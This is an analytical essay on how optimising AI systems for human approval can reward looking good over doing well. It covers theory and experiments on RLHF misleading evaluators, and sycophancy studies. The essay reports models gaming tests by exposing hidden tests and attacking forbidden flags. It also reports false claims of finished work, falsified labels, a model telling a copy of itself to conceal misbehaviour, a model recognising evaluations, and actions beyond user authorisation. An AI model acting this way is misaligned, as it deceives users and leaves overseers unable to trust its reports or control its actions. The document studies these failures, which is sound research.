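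*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the evaluator's error favours it over the truly best policy by at least as much as the true value lost. In the first installation example with q at 0.3, the error favours hiding by 2.6 points and the true value lost is 1. Errors that apply equally to every policy therefore do no harm. An evaluator who overrates every policy by 3 points will train the same system as one who makes no mistakes.

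A badly trained policy can also be better than it looks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent can put a client's money into an honest but opaque fund worth 10. The client cannot tell it from a fraud worth −20, thinks the two equally likely, and so values it at −5. A savings account is worth 6, and the client values it at 5. Training favours the savings account, even though the fund is worth more. This meets the definition of overjustification, because the client's underestimation falls from 15 to 1 while the true value falls by 4 points. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which the policy hides bad luck and gives up some reward to reveal good luck, though it had no control over the luck itself.

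The labels "deceptive inflation" and "overjustification" fit less well when an agent does nothing. In the logging example, suppose that attempts fail visibly half the time, at a value of −5, and that the agent may skip the installation. A quiet attempt is then worth 2.5 but looks worth 5d − 2.5, while a logged attempt is worth 1.5 and looks worth the same. Skipping is worth 0, but it always leaves a blank log and so looks worth 10d. It always looks better than a quiet attempt, and it looks better than a logged one when d exceeds 0.15. The more the user trusts blank logs, the less reason the agent has to install anything. Skipping is deceptive inflation, but it also counts as overjustification because it leaves no quiet successes for the user to underestimate. Both labels also apply to Lang and colleagues' simulation of a similar case, although "overjustification" is a poor name for skipping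 work.

### How suspicious should an evaluator be?

Lang and colleagues show that no policy can mislead an evaluator on average if the evaluator knows exactly which policy the agent is using, knows how the world responds to it, and reasons perfectly from the evidence. The policy's apparent value then equals its true value. In the first installation example, such an evaluator knows when the agent's policy is to hide errors. They score every blank log as a hidden failure, at −6, and every success at 9, so hiding errors gets an average score of 1.5, which is its true value. If the agent always skips the installation, they read the same blank log as a skipped installation and score it at 0. They could calculate either policy's average result without seeing any logs.

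Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It requires the evaluator to change how they interpret a blank log with every policy that training tries, but real evaluators give their feedback while the policy is still changing. A sensible general idea of what such agents tend to do is not enough. Emmons describes a robot that works in a room without a camera. The owner may know how often robots do a good job there, but cannot give this robot a better score on the days when it does a good job.

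A more practical suggestion is for evaluators to be suspicious. This works in the first installation example, where any q above 5/6 makes open work look best. The more people mind concealment, the less suspicion they need. If hiding errors lowered the value of the work by 45 points instead of 1, a blank log would look worth −50q, and a q just over 0.1 would be enough.

Suspicion causes trouble when the agent should do nothing. Suppose the program is hard to install and an attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, with all other values as before. An open attempt is then worth −3.5, so the agent should skip the installation. This table gives the values for both jobs.

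| Chance of success | What the agent does | True value | Apparent value if q = 0.3 | Apparent value if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Tries openly | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | Tries and hides errors | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 50% | Skips the installation | 0 | −1.8 | −5.4 |
| 10% | Tries openly | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 10% | Tries and hides errors | −4.5 | −0.6 | −3.9 |
| 10% | Skips the installation | 0 | −1.8 | −5.4 |

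With the trusting user, the agent learns to hide errors on both jobs. With the suspicious user, it learns to work openly on both, so it attempts the hard job, even though it will probably fail, to prove that it isn't hiding an error. The agent never learns to skip the hard job, whatever the value of q, because skipping an installation always leaves a blank log, while attempting it with errors hidden leaves a blank log at worst and sometimes a success message. Lang and colleagues find the same result in their version whenever the attempt has some chance of success but less than one in three.

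Filan describes this as a problem of balance. If people think a robot is 80% likely to deceive them, it will overjustify, and if they think it is 1% likely, it will deceive them, so they need a belief that leads training to produce a robot matching that belief. Emmons and his co-authors considered letting people strategically choose how they form beliefs, to get the best behaviour from training. The example of the hard installation job suggests that experience won't always lead people to a good choice. The suspicious user's agent never leaves a blank log, so the user never learns that a blank log could have meant the agent had sensibly left the computer alone.

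Sometimes no way of scoring what the judge sees will make the best action win. Lang and colleagues prove this with a small abstract example, which the plastered wall can illustrate. The builder can leave the wall open and the pipe leaking, plaster over the leak, or mend the pipe and then plaster. Mending is best, but it occasionally runs into trouble, and then the wall stays open. The homeowner sees either plaster or an open wall. If she scores plaster higher, plastering over the leak wins, because it produces plaster every time. If she scores the open wall higher, leaving it open wins. If she scores both the same, mending only ties with the other two, so she would have to see the pipe to make mending win.

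### What the score leaves out

A score can also omit something that matters, so that nobody even guesses at it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and gives a machine a score that covers only some of them. In the model, the person always prefers more of each attribute, the attributes compete for limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum. The machine keeps changing the world to raise its score until the score can go no higher.

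If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the score, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. This happens even though the score doesn't penalize the omitted attribute, as long as the resources have another use.

Their example is a website that ranks content for its users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and they value the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score. Suppose the site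 starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, and suppose no attribute can fall below 0 (these numbers are invented). The total is 16. As the machine shifts attention towards the scored attributes, the total rises to 20 when all four stand at 5, and someone who checked the site at that point would find that the score was working well. The machine continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the others are at 0. The score has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1, but the total has fallen to 14.1, below where it began.

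With a minimum of 0, the damage is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that it can be arbitrarily large if, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. This means that no attribute can go to plus or minus infinity while utility stays at that level. Under this condition, optimisation is guaranteed to end with utility below any given level, however low, if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition fails if attributes can make up for one another without limit. For example, if revenue and well-being always traded one for one and mattered equally, a million more of one and a million less of the other would leave the person no worse off.

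Hiding part of the world from evaluators is similar to, but not the same as, leaving an attribute out of a score. If that part leaves no trace in what evaluators see, and their beliefs about it never change, it adds the same amount to the apparent value of everything, which has the same effect as leaving it out of the score. But evaluators who suspect a problem there can respond to indirect signs of it, which isn't possible with a score that omits the attribute.

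The argument assumes that attributes compete, but they may not always do so. A chatbot that learns more medicine may give answers that are both more impressive and more accurate. The argument applies once such gains have run out. It also assumes that the machine keeps optimizing to the end, since the imaginary website did best about halfway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better if the score also covers changes to the rest of the world, or if the person revises the score at intervals.

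### Does training push that far?

Training starts from a language model that already has habits, and it does not search every possible policy. Suppose the agent in the first installation example initially works openly 99% of the time and hides errors 1% of the time. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the formula behind direct preference optimization implies that training multiplies the odds of hiding by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is how much higher the apparent value of hiding is and β is the strength of the penalty. When q is 0.3, Δ is 1.6 points. If β is 1, the odds rise about fivefold and the agent hides errors about 5% of the time. If β is 0.2, the odds rise about 3,000-fold and it hides errors about 97% of the time.

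The starting model's honest habits help, and a strong penalty can preserve most of them. But if the agent sometimes hides errors before training, it will do so more often afterwards at every setting of β, because the comparisons favour hiding. A stronger penalty also preserves the starting model's bad habits and slows the agent's learning of useful behaviour.

If the starting model never hides errors, its odds of hiding them are zero, and multiplying those odds changes nothing. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) makes the general point that a trained system's behaviour depends on what it tried during training as well as on what people rewarded. Emmons concedes that he and his co-authors studied the policy with the highest apparent value and did not analyse how training would reach it. A system that stops short of that policy may never have tried hiding errors.

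But the proof does not require a perfect search. Lang and colleagues prove the result for any two policies where one looks better than the other but is worse. After picking up a single habit that makes it look better but perform worse, a half-trained agent already shows deceptive inflation or overjustification compared with its earlier self. Early in training, most changes may well make a system both look better and do better, and the theorem does not rule those out.

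Limited search is also an unreliable safeguard as systems improve. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* quotes a finding from Pan's *Effects of Reward Misspecification* that more capable agents often achieve a higher score but a lower true reward than less capable ones. An agent that is skilled with computers can easily discover how to silence an error message.

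## Do trained systems learn to look better than they are?

To find out how often training favours a worse policy because it looks better, researchers need a measure of a system's performance that doesn't depend on the people judging it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; presented at ICLR 2025) had people judge language models' answers before and after training, using tasks with known right answers. Other researchers have since disputed what the paper shows.

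### An experiment with people as judges

In the question-answering task, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average. Wen and colleagues used a different model for each task, both with 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Each model first learned to imitate good examples and then went through reinforcement learning.

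For question answering, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model, trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a general one, trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how people check programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between people).

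The evaluators were 35 freelancers experienced in close reading and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. The freelancers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so they could only search for the relevant part. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

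| What training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

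Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, so the extra approval did not reflect better work. Readers who judged the model trained on the task-specific reward were right less than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its results cannot be explained by the trained model failing on questions that were harder to check.

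The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people either. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, where only ten people took part and the p-value was 0.049. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

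The evaluators' comments suggest how the trained models persuaded them. Before training, the question-answering model might start by defending answer A and end by defending answer B, which alerted evaluators. After training, its arguments were consistent. It invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions, such as official-looking statistics, were more convincing. Before training, the programming model's wrong programs usually failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, and they were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on those tests. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator and the earlier model's did not, although the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%.

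### A judge without the passage

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on this experiment, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR blog track, 2026). When they ran the experiment's code, their trained question-answering models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

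Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the models' inputs. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not assess whether an argument was true, only whether it resembled arguments that people had liked. The policy did receive the passage, but the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. When the researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the full and shortened passages, it classified more than 86% of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. Training could therefore improve the style of the policy's arguments but not their accuracy.

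The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect this limit rewarded dense code, which people would have found hard to read.

They corrected one of the three settings, question answering with the general reward model. Both the policy and the reward model received the whole passage, which required Llama 3.1, a newer model that accepts longer texts. The policy also had to reason before answering, and the reward model's new instructions distinguished verified quotations from invented ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

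Chandna and colleagues changed several things at once, so they also ran a version that left out the originally missing text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the score rose. They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the gaming of the reward model in the setting they studied. This run does not support so strong a claim, because accuracy did not fall even though the text was missing again. The newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too. They also count a run as gaming only if accuracy falls while the score rises, whereas Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Arguments could become more persuasive while accuracy stays at chance, but only human evaluators could show whether that happened, and the re-examination did not include any.

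Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique posted on the web forum LessWrong (2025). They describe the reward model's flaws as a deliberate part of the design. In their view, people with limited time cannot check a long article either, so a judge without the passage is a fair imitation of them. They point out that they never instructed the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception, or explicitly rewarded it. They add that shortened texts are common in the software researchers use for this kind of training, although the largest laboratories probably have the resources to avoid them.

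Chandna and colleagues object that Wen and colleagues' paper presents its training as standard practice without mentioning the missing passage or the shortened ones. Judges in the earlier research it cites also lacked the passage, but they had other help, such as an opposing debater or a tool that checked quotations.

Both sides accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, and OpenAI's withdrawn April 2025 update, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, fits that description. But Chandna and colleagues doubt that the experiment shows much about training on the judgments of paid evaluators, who work under instructions and have less of a stake in the answer.

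### What evidence is left

The defence of the reward model is reasonable but limited. Evaluators often can't see the information they need, and theory predicts problems in exactly those cases. The corrected experiment gave the judge the whole passage and marked the false quotations, so the rise in accuracy is what the theory predicts for a well-informed judge. This result doesn't refute the idea that poorly informed judges reward persuasion.

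The shortened passages are harder to defend. The answer was missing from the policy's text in more than 86% of cases, so an honest policy could not have done well. The question-answering results therefore don't show that training favored persuasion over accuracy. They do show that people become more willing to accept wrong answers when training has improved the arguments for them, and the re-examination doesn't change those human judgments.

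The programming result has held up better under criticism. About two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and in the LessWrong version the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults in the code explained most of the programming effect. But the reward in that task came from two easy tests, not human judgments. The result is evidence that a system trained to pass a shallow check can also get past people who check in a similar way.

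### Gaming a test and misleading a person

A system games an automatic test when it passes without doing the task as intended, and it misleads a person when it leaves them with a false belief about its work. A program that passes two easy tests and fails the other 32 has gamed a test, but it misleads people only if they believe it works. The robot hand that blocked the camera misled its evaluators without any automatic test.

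METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into the first problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

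Sol's time horizon therefore depends on how these attempts are scored. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. METR also tried leaving them out, which gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, but left several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It relied partly on other test scores to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

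Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's skill, since Sol might have been able to do the task honestly, but counting it as success credits Sol with work it did not do. METR also believes that a task's wording and instructions affect how often a model cheats, so a model's cheating rate partly reflects how it was tested.

METR's staff noticed the cheating, but a customer who saw only the 270-hour figure would badly misjudge what Sol could do. An automatic score that a system has gamed can mislead people who rely on it, even if the system never tells them anything false.

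The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on how it tested its next flagship model, describes a similar opportunity to cheat. OpenAI chose very hard hacking exercises, in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. It also planted another flag, easier to reach but off limits, in the equipment that runs the exercise. At the highest reasoning effort and without the product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of attempts. If the score counted only flags, Astra could easily look worse than a model that cheated.

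### False reports of finished work

A user usually learns what an AI agent has done from its final message, so several developers now test whether that message is true. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model works on coding tasks that the company chose because they tend to bring out dishonesty. Graders look for false claims that the model has completed an action, checked its work, used a tool or left something running in the background. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

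In a simpler test, the model gets a question that would normally require a search, but the search tool is broken. It fails if its final message doesn't mention the problem. Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products. The coding tasks were also deliberately difficult, so their results are weak evidence of how often users receive false reports.

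To test the models on something closer to ordinary work, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had both models write a new final turn for each. An AI monitor read the models' reasoning and actions and graded any misbehaviour from 1 to 4. It gave a grade of 1 or 2 to 13.62% of Astra's turns and 19.46% of Sol's. Overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success are typical of these grades, but so are other minor faults, so the figures are not rates of false reporting. Grades of 3 or above were much rarer, at 0.063% for Astra and 0.135% for Sol.

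Anthropic ran a related test for its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May. It gave the model a prepared record of a coding session that contained failures a user would probably miss, such as tests that had not passed and features that had not been built, and asked it in general terms to summarise the work. Opus 4.8 failed to disclose the problems in 3.7% of cases. Another test measured whether a model that notices a flaw in an analysis will report the resulting numbers as if nothing were wrong. Opus 4.8 was the first Anthropic model never to do so.

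These tests measure how current models behave, but they don't identify the cause. Wen and colleagues could compare the same model before and after one kind of training, but Astra and Sol differ in many ways. OpenAI credits Astra's improvement to changes throughout its training, from the texts it first learned from to how graders later scored it. Comparing Astra with Sol suggests that training can reduce false reports. It does not show that rewards for looking good caused them, though that would be an obvious explanation.

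### Error or deception?

A false report may be a mistake. A model that misreads a log and reports that all the tests passed has misled the user, but it hasn't concealed anything. OpenAI therefore measures factual errors separately from deception. One way to distinguish them is to check whether the system had the correct information. In the broken-search test, the model has just tried to search and failed, so ignorance is a poor explanation for an answer that doesn't mention the failure. A model could more easily overlook a failed test in a long record of a coding session.

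The behavior of the question-answering models that Wen and colleagues trained falls somewhere between hiding the right answer and making an honest mistake. The models mostly lacked the text they needed, so they were not hiding the answer. But they invented quotations and figures to support a guess, which is more like bluffing.

Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of deception inside the programming model. They used a detector that reads a network's internal activity, which had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On their own model's programs, it did little better than guessing. The model may have had no internal record that its programs were wrong, in which case its failures were closer to errors than to deception. Or it may have had such a record in a form that the detector could not read.

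For the Astra system card, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases, so chance does not explain the difference. The explanation of the harm may have made Astra more careful, which would also reduce ordinary errors. But in some follow-up conversations Astra repeated its false claims to a person or failed to correct them, which carelessness with labels would not explain so easily.

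Some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR are even harder to explain as mistakes. They included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Such an instruction makes little sense unless the system has, in some form, registered that there is something to hide. This is deception in a stronger sense than the one Emmons and his co-authors used, which did not require such awareness.

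### Do lower rates mean more honest systems?

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. In June, METR warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Astra, released in September, did misbehave much less on most of OpenAI's tests. It was also less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors rely on.

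Astra often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. In Apollo's tests, 50.6% of its samples at the highest reasoning effort contained reasoning that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, the figure was 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI compared the two models only on tasks where neither showed signs of suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra was behaving well only for the test, but it may have had suspicions that it did not write down.

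The improvement did not carry over to the next version. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in the company's own tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, mentioned both problems in explaining why the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

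Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. A more persistent system may also take more unauthorised steps that it should report, so the greater persistence and less accurate reports could be connected, but OpenAI has not yet established the cause. These accounts all draw on a single Wall Street Journal report and give no rates, so they don't show how large the setback was.

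According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to keep the same underlying model, investigate what went wrong and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This can make the model's reports more accurate only if the person or system assigning the reward can tell an accurate report from one that merely sounds accurate.

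## Do people approve of what works against them?

A user who praises an agent for work it never did would take back the praise on learning the truth. But sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, doesn't require hiding anything. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to walk out of his sister's birthday dinner, and it replies that he was protecting his peace of mind. He can read the whole answer, and he gives it a thumbs-up because he sincerely likes it. Whether it was good for him depends on other things, such as how it affects his relationship with his sister.

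### How often do chatbots take the user's side?

Earlier research mostly measured sycophancy with claims that have a right answer, such as whether Nice is the capital of France. Personal advice has no such answer, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared chatbots with people. They tested 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of texts. One set contained 3,027 requests for advice that columnists or Reddit users had already answered. Another contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had answered yes to all of these posts. The third contained 6,560 descriptions of potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. For the advice requests and harmful acts, an AI grader recorded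 whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

The *Science* paper reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, in Scientific American, treated this as a ratio, describing a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's view. Stanford, where most of the researchers work, also wrote "49% more often" (Stanford, 2026).

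The 49 is a difference in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) published the underlying counts in a preprint with the same title. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action in 39.1% of the replies that took a clear side. The models did so in 77.2% to 94.3%, with an average of 87.4%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. A 49% increase on the human rate would give only 58%. The headline figure appears to be an average of this gap and the results for the other two sets, 51% and 47%. It cannot be a relative increase for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there is zero.

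That zero arises because the researchers chose only posts on which the community had sided against the poster, and it makes the Reddit result weaker than it looks. The models had to choose between two verdicts, and they cleared the poster in 51% of cases, about as often as a coin toss would. This shows that they often disagreed with the community. To show a bias towards the poster, the test would also need posts on which the community had sided with the poster.

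The advice requests provide better evidence, but the size of the gap depends on which replies are counted. The main comparison leaves out replies in which the grader found no clear stance, which made up 68.5% of the human replies and 57% to 86% of the models' replies. With those included, people explicitly endorsed the user's action in about 12% of replies and GPT-5 in about 39%. Two of the smaller models were roughly level with people, but most models still flattered more than people did. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and models released since then may behave differently.

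### What flattery did to the people who read it

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one, a man visiting his brother's house tells his family that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. In each dispute, the community had judged the poster to be wrong and GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read either GPT-4o's reassuring reply or a rewritten one that agreed with the community.

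In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. The table gives the estimated effect of flattery in each experiment, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants rated | Scenarios, tone varied (804 people) | Scenarios, stated source varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
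|---|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. Neither a warmer tone nor being told that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to either judgment about the conflict, although participants trusted a supposed human adviser more. Knowing that the flattery came from a machine therefore gave them little protection.

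One possible explanation is that flattery keeps attention on the user. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the flattering chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical one. Participants were about equally likely to call either chatbot objective without being prompted (7% for the flattering one and 8% for the critical one). *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three other experiments in which flattering chatbots raised people's opinions of themselves. Their participants considered the flattering chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased.

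The comparison chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference of about one point in how right people felt could therefore come from flattery raising their confidence, criticism lowering it, or both. The researchers left out a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval. People rated the flattering chatbot less than half a point higher than one that had criticized them for eight turns, which does not suggest a strong desire for praise. But even a small advantage can shape a system if training rewards it across many conversations.

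It is also unclear who was in the wrong in the conflicts discussed in the live conversations, because the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. A participant who had done nothing wrong lost nothing by not wanting to apologise. The scenarios largely avoid this problem because outsiders had already judged them, but the participants who read them had no relationship of their own to repair.

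### An update that users liked

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update shows the risk of using this kind of approval both to train a model and to test it. The company released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI found that it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

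Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the model. The users seemed to like it. The company's automated test results also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, and later said this was "the wrong call". The trial could not have corrected the training data's bias towards agreeable answers, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the data did.

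Thumbs ratings can still be useful as a reward because, as OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong with the answer. OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part for weakening its main reward signal, which it said had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI reported no test of the update without the thumbs data, so the episode does not show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

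Paid or more careful evaluators can also favour agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and others, found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Ordinary comparisons of two answers can therefore train a model to flatter, even if the evaluator has no personal stake in either answer.

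In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. Long-term satisfaction is harder to measure than a thumbs-up, and by the time it can be measured, the user may have forgotten which answer helped.

### Ratings in the moment and signs of regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) compared users' approval with signs of disempowerment in Claude conversations. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

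The researchers used an AI model to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them. They mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what a person values or does next. For example, someone who asks Claude to write every message to a new partner has handed over a personal decision, but may be happy with the messages. The most common severe form was the potential for distorted beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

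To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for all three kinds of potential and across topics, so it does not simply reflect frustrated programmers lowering the average.

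The ratings diverged once a conversation contained signs of actual harm. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who appeared to have acted or made a value judgment against their own values gave far fewer. In the December conversations, some people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had come to believe in conspiracies that Claude had confirmed, and had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of this second group still believed in the conspiracies and expressed no regret.

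The low ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. The classifier often recognised a harmful action by the user's regret, so it partly selected people who were already dissatisfied. It could detect regret only if the user came back to the same conversation to express it. Someone whose message ended a friendship may never have told Claude, and an earlier thumbs-up would still have counted as approval. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and the study has no ratings from the same users for less accommodating answers.

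The high ratings for false beliefs are easier to interpret. A person who believes that the neighbours are spying on them has no reason to complain when Claude agrees, so their thumbs-up measures how convincing the confirmation was. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorted beliefs most often came from Claude agreeing with what users already thought, and rarely from outright invention.

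They also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward such answers. They had a model write 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, then picked the answer that a reward model scored highest from progressively larger samples. Selecting answers with this reward model, which was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The reward model was therefore less biased than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, which fits OpenAI's description of its main reward signal. But it did not reliably correct for disempowering replies either, and the AI grader that labelled them was noisy.

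### The longer record of recommender systems

Social media systems learned from what people like in the moment before chatbots did. Social media companies rank posts largely by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, replies, viewing time and similar behaviour. Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the *Science* study, said in a story carried by the radio station WYSU (2026) that sycophantic chatbots, like social media, create "addictive, personalized feedback loops".

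In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan explained how engagement can mislead even a well-meaning company. In their model, a user has two sets of preferences. An impulsive self takes the next item if it is tempting enough, while a considered self weighs the item's value against other uses of the time. The company wants to satisfy the considered self but sees only what the user consumes.

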